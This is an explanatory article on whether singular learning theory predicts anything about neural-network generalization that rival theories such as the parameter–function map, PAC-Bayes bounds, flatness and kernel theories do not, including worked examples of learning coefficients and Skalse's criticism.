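# Does singular learning theory predict anything about deep learning that rival theories do not?

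## What singular learning theory says about generalization

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students have developed it since the end of the twentieth century, using tools from algebraic geometry. Neural networks are such models, and since about 2020 a small group of researchers has argued that the theory explains why very large networks predict well on new data. Others doubt that it adds anything to older explanations, or that theorems about Bayesian learning apply to networks as engineers train them.

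### The generalization puzzle

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match the correct answers on a set of training examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly uses a small batch of examples to compute which way each weight should move, then takes a short step in that direction. Engineers then check the network on test data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. The generalization error is how much higher the network's loss is on such new data than the loss of the best possible predictions.

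*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the classical statistical reasoning about when a model generalizes. If the class of functions the model can express is narrow enough for the amount of data, then with high probability its error on the training examples is close to its error on new ones. This guarantee does not cover a class wide enough to fit any set of labels, and statisticians usually worried that such a model would learn the noise along with the pattern.

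Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that working image networks are in this position. They used CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. A network with 1,649,402 weights correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images, without any of the usual methods for discouraging complicated solutions. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again. The network still got every training image right, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, about the 10% expected from guessing.

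A smaller network can fit arbitrary labels too. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labeling of n examples with d numbers each. For all 60,000 images, at 3,072 numbers per image, that is 123,072 weights. Such a network therefore has weight settings that get every training image right and every test image wrong. The puzzle is why training in practice does not end up at those settings.

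### Bayesian learning and singular models

Singular learning theory comes at the puzzle through an idealized learner that works quite differently from SGD. A Bayesian learner never settles on one weight setting. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) over all settings w. Each setting gives the observed data some probability, its likelihood, and Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that it sums to one. The outcome is the posterior. If L(w) is the average loss of setting w on n training examples, where loss means minus the logarithm of the probability that w gave to the correct answer, then

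posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n·L(w)).

To predict, the learner averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior.

Two settings of the weights with the same loss and the same prior density have the same posterior density. If two regions of weight space fit the data equally well and have the same prior density, the region with the larger volume of good settings therefore has more posterior probability. The volume is larger where the weights can change in more ways without making the fit worse.

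In a regular model, different parameters give different predictions, and the loss has a single minimum around which it rises in every direction like a bowl. As data accumulate, the posterior shrinks to a Gaussian around that minimum, at a rate that depends only on the number of parameters. A model is singular if different parameters can give the same predictions, or if the loss is flat to second order in some direction at its minimum.

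Neural networks are singular. For example, if a hidden neuron's output weight is zero, nothing it computes reaches the rest of the network, so its incoming weights can take any values. If that neuron reads all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR10 image, it has 3,072 weights that have no effect. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) checked feedforward networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. The loss of these networks has flat directions at every optimal setting, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged.

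That doubling-and-halving symmetry is present everywhere, so it does not favor one solution over another. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, made this point to Filan in the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He said the interesting freedom varies from solution to solution, like the freedom created by an idle neuron, which exists only where the network is not using that neuron.

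### The learning coefficient

The theory measures this freedom with a volume. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss of setting w, averaged over the true source of the data, exceeds the lowest loss that any setting reaches. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all settings with K(w) no greater than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When λ is small, the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases.

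Two models with two weights each show the difference. In both, the prior is uniform over the square where each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the true answer is zero plus noise. One model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 from two unrelated inputs of the same size. Its excess loss is w1² + w2², up to a constant factor. The weights with excess loss of at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The square has area 4, so the disc fills a fraction V(ε) = (π/4)·ε of it. This gives λ = 1 and m = 1, which is the regular case, where λ is half the number of parameters.

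The other model is a chain, one hidden neuron with incoming weight w1 and output weight w2, and it predicts w2·w1·x. Its excess loss is proportional to w1²w2². *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) also uses this example. The excess loss is zero exactly when at least one weight is zero, so the best settings are the two axes of the square, and the near-best settings form a cross around them. In the quadrant where both weights are positive, every w2 is near-best when w1 is below √ε, which gives an area of √ε. For larger w1, w2 can go up to √ε/w1, and adding up those strips gives another √ε · log(1/√ε). The total is V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

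At a tolerance of 0.001, the disc takes up 0.08% of the square and the cross 14%. At one millionth, the cross still takes up 0.8%, about ten thousand times the disc's share. Ordinary flatness only multiplies the volume of near-best settings by a fixed factor. For example, making the bowl a hundred times shallower in one direction makes this volume ten times larger at every small tolerance, which changes the constant c but not λ.

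When the excess loss looks locally like a sum of d′ squares and is completely flat in the remaining directions, λ is d′/2. For example, a loss with ten weights and eight squares has λ = 4. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters. This number need not be whole, since *Singular learning theory*, a set of lecture slides by Pepin Lehalleur (2024), lists w1²w2²(w1 + w2)², for which λ is 1/3 and 2λ is 2/3.

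Unlike a parameter count, λ depends on the function being learned. Suppose the hidden neuron in the chain takes two inputs, so that the model has three weights and predicts a·(b1·x1 + b2·x2). If the true output is always zero, setting a to zero is enough to match it, and λ is 1/2. If the true output is x1, the weights have to meet two conditions, a·b1 = 1 and a·b2 = 0, and λ is 1. So the harder target doubles the effective size of the same model. Murfet and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments on small networks.

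The exponent computed from only the settings around one particular solution is called the local learning coefficient. Edmund Lau, Murfet and Susan Wei introduced it for neural networks, along with a way to estimate it by sampling. The smallest local coefficient among the best solutions is the λ of the whole model. Advocates of the theory call a solution "simple" when its local learning coefficient is low, and critics object that they assume a low coefficient corresponds to simplicity in any ordinary sense.

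### Free energy and the λ/n law

The learning coefficient enters Bayesian learning through the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total weight of the posterior before rescaling:

F = −log ∫ φ(w) · exp(−n·L(w)) dw.

A low free energy F means that the model, including its prior, gave the data a high probability. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) expresses F as the total training loss, averaged over the posterior, plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. F is therefore higher when the model fits the data badly or when the posterior has to move far from the prior.

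A rough argument shows where λ comes in. After n examples, a setting with excess loss K has its weight cut by a factor of about exp(−nK), so only settings with K below roughly 1/n still count. The integral is then about exp(−nL) times V(1/n), where L is now the training loss at the best setting. Put 1/n into the volume law, take minus the logarithm, and the result is

F = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term.

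This is hard to prove when the best settings form a set with corners and crossings, and when the training loss fluctuates around its average. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews the proof. It relies on a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, which shows that a suitable change of variables turns any analytic excess loss, piece by piece, into a product of even powers of the coordinates. So every singular model can be made to look locally like the chain with its w1²w2², apart from factors that record how the change of variables stretches volume.

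The expected generalization error of the Bayesian learner follows from the free energy. F is the running total of the losses the learner makes if it predicts the examples one after another, so the loss on the next example is the increase in F from n to n + 1. The increase in λ log n is about λ/n, and therefore

expected generalization error ≈ λ/n.

For comparison, the classical theory of regular models has a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n, for d parameters, and an expected error of d/2n. With n = 1,000, natural logarithms, and the bounded term left out:

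| | w1² + w2² | w1²w2² |
|---|---|---|
| λ and m | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 2 |
| λ log n | 6.91 | 3.45 |
| −(m−1) log log n | 0 | −1.93 |
| Penalty in F | 6.91 | 1.52 |
| Classical penalty, (d/2) log n | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Expected error, λ/n | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| Classical error, d/2n | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The bounded term is not negligible at n = 1,000. Computing the two integrals directly, without sampling noise, gives 7.15 and 2.08 instead of 6.91 and 1.52. The effect of the multiplicity also fades slowly as n grows. It contributes −1/(n log n) to the loss on the next example, which here reduces the 0.0005 by 0.00014.

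For real networks, the gap between the two penalties can be very large. For the CIFAR10 network, with d = 1,649,402 and n = 50,000, the classical formula gives an expected excess loss of 16.5, while blind guessing among ten classes has a loss of only log 10, or 2.3. The classical penalty in the free energy is 8.9 million, while blind guessing has a total loss of about 115,000. Statisticians add this penalty to the total training loss to get the Bayesian information criterion, a score for comparing models. Anyone who relied on that score would reject the network. Murfet and colleagues call this use of the criterion a mathematical error because its derivation assumes a regular model. If λ/n held at this size, an excess loss of 0.1 would require a λ of about 5,000, compared with a d/2 of about 825,000.

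But the formula does not guarantee that λ is that small. For a singular model that can express the true distribution, the general theorem gives only λ ≤ d/2, and how far λ falls below d/2 depends on the network and the data. Exact values are scarce. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe derived them for two-layer linear networks and Aoyagi derived them for deep linear networks, but only upper bounds are known for many networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. The theory makes progress by turning the generalization puzzle into a question about the size of λ, but it does not yet answer that question for any large network in use.

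### Competition between solutions

The free energy formula also holds within each region of weight space. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, divides the space into regions, each with its own lowest loss and learning coefficient λ. The posterior concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. Among regions with equal loss, that is the one with the smallest λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the term "internal model selection" for a Bayesian learner's tendency to favor solutions with low λ without being instructed to prefer simple ones. When losses differ, accuracy trades off against low λ, and accuracy matters more as the amount of data n grows, because nL grows much faster than λ log n.

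Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B and a learning coefficient 2 lower. B overtakes A when 0.01·n exceeds 2 log n, at about 1,460 examples. Around that number, nearly all the posterior moves from A to B fairly abruptly, which is a phase transition in the theory's sense.

The example also illustrates Watanabe's warning that the region with the lowest free energy does not always have the lowest generalization error. B's disadvantage on new data is 2/n, which drops below 0.01 after 200 examples. Between 200 and 1,460 examples, the posterior concentrates on the simpler solution, although the more complex one would predict better. So even a perfect Bayesian learner can favor a solution with lower λ over one that generalizes better.

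### What the theorems assume

The proofs assume that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Networks with smooth neurons can meet this condition. ReLU networks generally do not, because ReLU neurons have a kink at zero. Pepin Lehalleur says that in practice researchers pretend everything is close enough to analytic, and that this seems to work.

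The theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source and that the model can reproduce that source's distribution exactly at some setting of its weights. Watanabe replaces the second condition with a weaker one on the variance of the loss differences between settings; where that fails too, the free energy behaves differently. The prior must also be positive around the best settings. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for statisticians who want to stay neutral, is zero at the singularities, and with it λ is at least d/2, so singular models lose their whole advantage.

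The most demanding assumption is that n goes to infinity while the network stays fixed. With random labels, the true probability of every class is one tenth, whatever the image, and any network can express that by ignoring its input. With enough data, a Bayesian learner would arrive at this prediction and stop memorizing. The networks of Zhang and colleagues, with 33 weights per training image, memorized all the labels, so they were either far from the limit or not behaving like Bayesian learners. Pepin Lehalleur noted that Watanabe's proofs do contain bounds for every finite n, but knew of nobody who had used them.

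The λ/n law applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas SGD produces a single weight setting. For a single setting, such as the one that fits the training data best, Murfet and colleagues give the expected error as C/n, where C is generally larger than λ in singular models. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory's account of learning in stages as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only conjecturally related to SGD, and Levine also lists that connection as an open problem.

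### From statistics to AI safety

For two decades, the theory was studied mostly by Watanabe's circle in Japan, who used it to choose between statistical models. The 2020 paper by Murfet, Wei and their colleagues at the University of Melbourne presented it to deep learning researchers as an explanation of why large networks work. People worried about AI safety then took an interest, because a theory of which solution training selects might help predict how a system behaves in situations where its training examples do not determine its behavior. Timaeus, a research organization founded in 2023, works on this application. Timaeus (2026) described itself as a team of about 20, with Murfet as director of research.

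The dispute is over whether the learning coefficient predicts anything about trained networks that rival theories contradict or leave open. If it does, a second question is whether the prediction holds for networks trained with SGD or only for the Bayesian learner that the theorems describe.

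## What the rival theories already predict, and what would count as a distinctive prediction

Several other theories also explain why large networks predict well on new data. Most of them contain a quantity that is small for solutions that are simple by some measure, so evidence that training favors simple solutions does not distinguish between them. A prediction is distinctive if it follows from one theory and its rivals contradict it or leave it open.

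### Four checks

Four questions help to judge how far a result favors one theory over the others:

1. Does the result follow from the theory without added assumptions?
2. Did someone state it before the observation?
3. Do rival theories contradict it or leave it open?
4. Do the theory's conditions hold in the experiment?

Random labels illustrate the problem of added assumptions. Networks take longer to fit them than to fit true labels, though *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes the extra time as small. Singular learning theory does not imply any delay, because a Bayesian posterior has no training time. An advocate can add the assumption that SGD takes longer to reach solutions with a high learning coefficient. But then the observation tests the theory and the assumption together,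 and the predicted delay comes mostly from the assumption.

Watanabe developed singular learning theory well before Zhang and colleagues published their experiments in 2016, so he cannot have built it to fit their results. But the theory did not imply that those networks would generalize, because it does not fix the size of λ. Murfet, Wei and their colleagues applied it to the puzzle only in 2020, when the result was well known.

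The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the philosopher Alan Musgrave's standard, which counts a result as novel for a theory if the best competing theory does not imply it. Astronomers knew how Mercury's orbit shifts before Einstein published general relativity, but the shift still favored relativity because it did not follow in any straightforward way from Newton's mechanics. The success of large networks does not favor singular learning theory in this way, since every rival below is at least compatible with that success.

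The λ/n law is a theorem about Bayesian learners, so an SGD-trained network that misses λ/n doesn't refute it, and a match would still need explaining. The conditions of rival theories need the same scrutiny. Valle Pérez and colleagues relied on a formula for infinitely wide networks, so they tested it on a network with two hidden layers of 784 neurons. They drew ten million random weight settings and recorded how often each labeling of ten handwritten digits came up. The frequencies agreed closely with the formula, which supports using it at that width, at least for small sets of images.

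### Why fitting a known result counts for less

Philosophers use the term "accommodation" for fitting a theory to known results. Patrick Maher compared it with prediction in a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites them, and forecasts heads for the next flip. Another forecasts all 100 flips in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip, because the first could have recited any sequence.

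Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting. Someone who adjusts a theory until it matches the data may also fit it to noise in the data, just as a polynomial with enough terms can pass through every noisy point.

Not everyone accepts that it matters whether a theory came before the data. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and thought that successful predictions impress us because a theory proposed in advance usually has other support. Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the view that data give no support to a theory built to accommodate them. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, finds that 30% are black, and concludes that about 30% of all the tickets in it are black. The data suggested the conclusion and also support it well. According to *State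 of the field*, philosophers who favor prediction now largely agree that accommodated evidence counts for something.

The two examples differ in how much the theorist could adjust. The urn leaves one number to estimate, while 99 coin flips allow 2^99 different sequences. Someone who uses singular learning theory to explain a training result afterwards can choose which regions of weight space compete, which prior to use, and how SGD relates to the posterior, but a prediction requires making those choices before seeing the result.

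### The parameter–function map

The parameter–function map is the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. Ard Louis, a physicist at Oxford, and colleagues including Guillermo Valle Pérez, Chris Mingard and Joar Skalse argue that far more settings lead to simple functions than to complicated ones. For random weights, the probability of a function f obeys

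P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b).

K(f), the descriptive complexity of f, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, this upper limit is about a billion times lower for a function that takes 50 bits to describe than for one that takes 20.

No algorithm can compute K exactly, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a standard compression method can shorten the list of a function's outputs. They drew up to ten billion weight settings for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3·10^38) possible functions. Some functions came up many times, which would almost certainly not happen in ten billion draws if all functions were equally likely. The probabilities fitted a formula in which the most common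 function has a probability of about 1%, and all the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity.

The evidence for this bias comes mainly from sampling and from proofs for simplified networks. The inequality alone does not prove the bias, since it would also hold if every function were equally likely.

*Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) separates two hypotheses. The first is that the map from parameters to functions is strongly biased toward functions with low descriptive complexity. The second is that this bias explains most of what trained networks learn, while the optimizer has only a second-order effect. Good generalization also requires that the data come from a function that is simple in a similar sense.

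The account makes testable predictions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the bias should hardly depend on the number of parameters once a network can express nearly all functions, so adding parameters should not cause overfitting. Louis also describes the bias fading in deep tanh networks when the random weights have a large spread, so generalization should get worse there. In singular learning theory, widening a prior that is positive everywhere leaves λ unchanged, so the leading term of the free energy gives no reason to expect worse generalization.

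### PAC-Bayes bounds and soft inductive biases

PAC-Bayes bounds are guarantees that the error on new data stays below a certain level with high probability. They depend on how far a learner has moved from a prior chosen before seeing the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these bounds and a simpler relative, which dates back to 1984, already account for the behavior that Zhang and colleagues found puzzling. For errors between 0 and 1, the simpler bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

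error on new data ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

P(h) is the prior probability of the function h that training found, and K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest description of h. If the prior favors functions with short descriptions, log(1/P(h)) is at most K(h)·log 2. The size of a compressed file that encodes h gives an upper limit on K(h).

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, has an error at most 0.24 above its training error. For the CIFAR10 network with 1,649,402 weights, stored without compression at 32 bits per weight, the limit is about 19, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the trained network compresses. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

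Wilson calls the underlying idea a soft inductive bias, which favors some solutions over others in a model that can still express almost anything. For example, a high-order polynomial with a penalty that increases with the order of each term fits linear data with a straight line but can also fit pure noise. A model therefore doesn't have to be a neural network to be able to memorize noise and yet generalize from structured data.

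Valle Pérez and colleagues combined PAC-Bayes with the parameter–function map. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights classify all m training examples correctly. If a learner picks a function at random from those that fit, in proportion to prior probability, its expected error ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The networks were trained on 10,000 images in two classes. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the bound on the error was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. That bound corresponds to a P(U) of roughly e^(−1,400), compared with e^(−6,931) for labels set by coin flips. On CIFAR10, the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the error was 32.0%. Replacing more labels with random ones lowered P(U) by many orders of magnitude and raised both the bound and the error.

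This bound is closely related to singular learning theory, because −ln P(U) is the free energy of a learner that rejects any weights that make a training mistake. Weights with error rate ε fit all m examples with probability about e^(−εm), so P(U) is roughly the prior volume of weights with an error rate below 1/m. If that volume shrinks as (1/m)^λ, the bound is about (λ ln m)/m. So PAC-Bayes already gives a tighter bound when the volume of low-error weights is larger, and singular learning theory adds a claim about how fast that volume shrinks as m grows.

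### Flatness

Flatness is how little the loss rises when the weights move away from a solution. The usual measure is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Large eigenvalues of the Hessian mean that the loss rises steeply in some directions, and researchers call the largest one the sharpness. Another summary is the effective dimensionality,

N = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α),

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues and α is a small constant. It roughly counts the eigenvalues well above α.

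Flatness-based theories predict that flatter solutions do better on new data. One argument for this uses a PAC-Bayes bound. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) explains that if adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight barely changes the training loss, the bound's complexity term contains ‖w‖²/σ², so a solution that tolerates more noise gets a tighter bound. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes other bounds, which limit the error of all solutions at which an optimizer can remain stable.

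A well-known objection is that the Hessian can change while the function stays the same. The chain with one hidden neuron predicts w2·w1·x. If the true output is x, the excess loss is proportional to (w1·w2 − 1)². At w1 = w2 = 1, the Hessian of this expression has eigenvalues 0 and 4. At w1 = 10 and w2 = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalues are 0 and about 200. The local learning coefficient is 1/2 at both points.

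Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that, for an analytic loss, the number of nonzero eigenvalues at a local minimum is at most 2λ. The two are equal when the loss is a sum of squares, so counting eigenvalues then gives the same answer as singular learning theory. The two numbers differ when the loss rises more slowly than a square. For example, a loss of w⁴ has no nonzero eigenvalues at its minimum, but its 2λ is 1/2.

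To avoid the problem, some physicists measure a solution's flatness by the number of low-loss solutions near it, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) explains. That measure is close to the volume V(ε) in singular learning theory, so a result that supports one will often support the other.

### Biases of SGD itself

The theories above mostly describe the set of good solutions. Other theories hold that the training method selects among those solutions. With full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, a solution is stable only if its sharpness is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the size of each step. Huang and Deng report that sharpness often rises during such training until it reaches this limit. In the chain, a learning rate of 0.02 gives a limit of 100, so gradient descent can settle at w1 = w2 =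 1 but not at w1 = 10 and w2 = 0.1, even though the function and λ are the same.

Small batches add noise. For small learning rates, Huang and Deng approximate SGD by

dw = −∇L dt + √(η/S) · C^(1/2) dB,

where S is the batch size, C is the covariance of the gradients from single examples, and dB is random noise. The ratio η/S acts like a temperature. But unlike ordinary heat, the noise has different strengths in different directions and changes from place to place.

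Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found a consequence of that variation. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights and biases, they receive identical gradients, so SGD can never separate them. With most common activation functions, a neuron whose weights and bias are all zero also stays that way. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons therefore has 100 sets of weight settings that SGD cannot leave because a particular neuron is zero, and 4,950 that it cannot leave because a particular pair of neurons match.

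Noise can pull a network toward such a set, because the noise that would push it away vanishes there. In one dimension, with the set at zero, the pull wins when

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0.

L″ is the curvature of the loss, and D, the strength of the noise, is proportional to η/S, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose L″(0) is −1, so that the loss alone pushes the network away from zero. If D″(0) is 1, the sum L″(0) + D″(0)/2 is −0.5 and the network escapes. Quadrupling the learning rate raises D″(0) to 4 and the sum to 1, so the network collapses to zero, although this raises the training loss.

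Ganguli (2023), in *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, reported large groups of nearly identical neurons in two standard image networks. In VGG-16, these groups appeared only in layers after the width doubles from 256 to 512 channels.

Dead and duplicate neurons are also a form of redundancy that can lower a learning coefficient, so finding them in a trained network fits both theories. Varying the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/S) with the data fixed is more informative, because Chen and colleagues' condition predicts when collapse starts, while singular learning theory includes neither quantity.

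### Kernel and mean-field theories

Another group of theories makes training solvable by letting the number of neurons per layer, N, go to infinity. With the usual scaling of the initial weights, each weight then moves so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. Researchers call this the lazy regime. Its central quantity is the neural tangent kernel,

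Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where f is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to the starting weights. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. For squared loss, the part of the training error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ shrinks as exp(−κt), so a hundred times smaller κ means a hundred times slower learning.

This explains why random labels take longer. On average, random labels spread evenly over all eigenvectors, so with 50,000 images the top 100 account for only 0.2% of the labels' variation. If the true labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large κ, the network learns them sooner.

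*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel also accurately predicts test error for linearized networks, once one accounts for the structure of the input data. But these networks do not learn new internal features, and kernel theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

Dividing the network's output by N instead of √N forces the neurons to move, which gives the rich regime. Mean-field theory describes it by following the distribution ρ of neurons instead of single weights:

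f(x) = ∫ a·σ(w·x) ρ(a, w) da dw,

where w and a are a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and σ is its activation function. Simon and colleagues show the difference with a network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate a network of three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the neurons grew and lined up with the three target directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss fell.

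When the initial weights are very small, rich networks often learn a task one part at a time. Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, do this in an order that researchers can calculate. So a network can learn in sudden steps with a fixed amount of data, without any phase transition in a Bayesian posterior.

### Where the predictions differ

The clearest difference concerns two solutions that are equally accurate on the training distribution. Ignoring multiplicity, singular learning theory predicts that the posterior odds in favor of the solution with the lower learning coefficient λ grow in proportion to n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between the two coefficients. If Δλ is 2, ten times more data makes the odds a hundred times larger.

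The parameter–function map account instead groups weights by the labels they give to a fixed set of inputs. The odds between two functions that both fit the training data are P(f)/P(g), and they stay the same as long as both keep fitting. This contradicts singular learning theory in the published version, which uses hard labels. A version that outputs probabilities would be an ordinary Bayesian calculation and should agree with singular learning theory.

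Counting nonzero Hessian eigenvalues also predicts a preference that grows with the amount of data, but sometimes with a different exponent. Suppose the loss rises as w⁴ around one solution and as w² around another. In singular learning theory, λ is 1/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second, so ten thousand times more data multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 10. The eigenvalue count treats the w⁴ direction as completely flat, so it would multiply those odds by 100.

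In the table, "predicts" means that the result follows from the theory's central formula under its usual assumptions. "Allows" means that the result fits the theory but needs a further assumption, or that the theory only gives an upper bound on the error. PAC-Bayes never gets more than "allows" because a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. Singular learning theory also gets "allows" for the success of large models, since it does not derive how small λ is. The parameter–function map account gets "predicts" because researchers can estimate P(U) before any training.

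Two rows cover dependence on data size. The asterisk marks the only row where singular learning theory makes a prediction that its rivals do not. That prediction is a theorem about Bayesian learners and need not hold for SGD.

| Observation or possible result | Singular learning theory | Parameter–function map | PAC-Bayes | Flatness | SGD's own bias | Kernel and mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
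| Large models generalize | allows | predicts | allows | allows | allows | predicts |
| Random labels are learned more slowly | silent | allows | silent | silent | silent | predicts |
| Flat solutions do better | allows | allows | allows | predicts | allows | silent |
| Sudden transitions during training | allows | silent | silent | silent | allows | predicts (rich regime) |
| Test error falls with more data | predicts | allows | allows | silent | silent | predicts |
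| Odds between equally accurate solutions change as n^Δλ * | predicts | contradicts | allows | allows | silent | silent |
| Results depend on the optimizer | silent | allows (small effect) | allows | allows | predicts | allows |

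## The objection that the theory assumes simplicity instead of deriving it

A preference for low learning coefficients can explain why networks predict well, but only if low-coefficient solutions are also simple in some ordinary sense and simple functions tend to be right about new data. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland (2023) set out a chain of equivalences from complex singularities to fewer effective parameters, simpler functions and better generalization. He listed obstacles and said the claim was still conjectural for real networks. He did not prove that fewer effective parameters mean simpler functions, and Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that this cannot be proved without assumptions from outside the theory.

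### Skalse's argument

Joar Skalse, who had worked on the parameter–function map, takes the puzzle to be about small amounts of data. A polynomial with 500,000 adjustable terms should do badly after fitting 50,000 points, but a network with 500,000 weights does well after training on 50,000 images of digits. (The contrast is less sharp than that. A commenter pointed out that in many polynomial regression tasks, adding higher terms keeps improving the loss once the polynomial can fit all the data.) The argument then has four steps:

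1. How a learner generalizes depends on its inductive bias, meaning which functions it favors among those that fit the data.
2. For a Bayesian learner, the prior over parameters and the parameter–function map determine that bias.
3. Singular learning theory abstracts from both.
4. So the theory cannot explain generalization.

Skalse calls the theory's bound on generalization error a "Bayesian sleight of hand". The bound implies that the learner should expect to do well relative to its own prior, which is useful only if that prior suits real-world problems.

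Skalse's own explanation of generalization combines the 2^(−K) law for the parameter–function map with the claim that SGD picks more or less at random among the weight settings that fit the training data. To repair singular learning theory, an advocate would have to assume that the map favors simple functions and that regions with a low learning coefficient contain those functions. Skalse thinks both assumptions are probably true of neural networks. But the first already explains generalization, so on this view singular learning theory adds nothing to the explanation.

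Step 3 is wrong as it stands. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions. A different map gives a different λ. The theory does abstract from the value of λ, because its theorems hold for any analytic map and λ has to be worked out case by case. A weaker form of Skalse's argument therefore still holds. The theorems don't imply that λ is small for simple functions, so that has to be shown for the particular map.

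### The polynomial example

Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ1·x⁴ + θ2θ3·x³ + θ4θ5θ6·x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10·x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15.

It sees one data point, x = 1 and y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and 1 is intuitively the best guess. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, so the learner is biased toward the complicated answer. (The first published version had the products in the opposite order, with θ1 as the constant term. A commenter noticed that this favored the constant function, and Skalse reversed them.)

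A direct calculation does not support this. At x = 1, the prediction is the sum of the five coefficients, and θ1 enters that sum with slope 1 whatever the other parameters are. Near every setting that fits, the loss therefore rises quadratically in one direction and is flat in the other 14. So the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 at all of these settings and gives no reason to prefer any of the five functions.

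Suppose instead that the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, and that the true function is either 1 or x⁴. Each coefficient then imposes one condition, leaving ten of the 15 directions free. In both cases λ is 5/2, and only the multiplicity m differs. If a product of r parameters must equal zero, its solutions form r sets that cross, like the two axes in the chain with one hidden neuron, but there are no crossings if the product must equal 1. Combining the five coefficients gives m = 11 for x⁴ and m = 7 for 1. This difference favors x⁴, but only through the log log n term.

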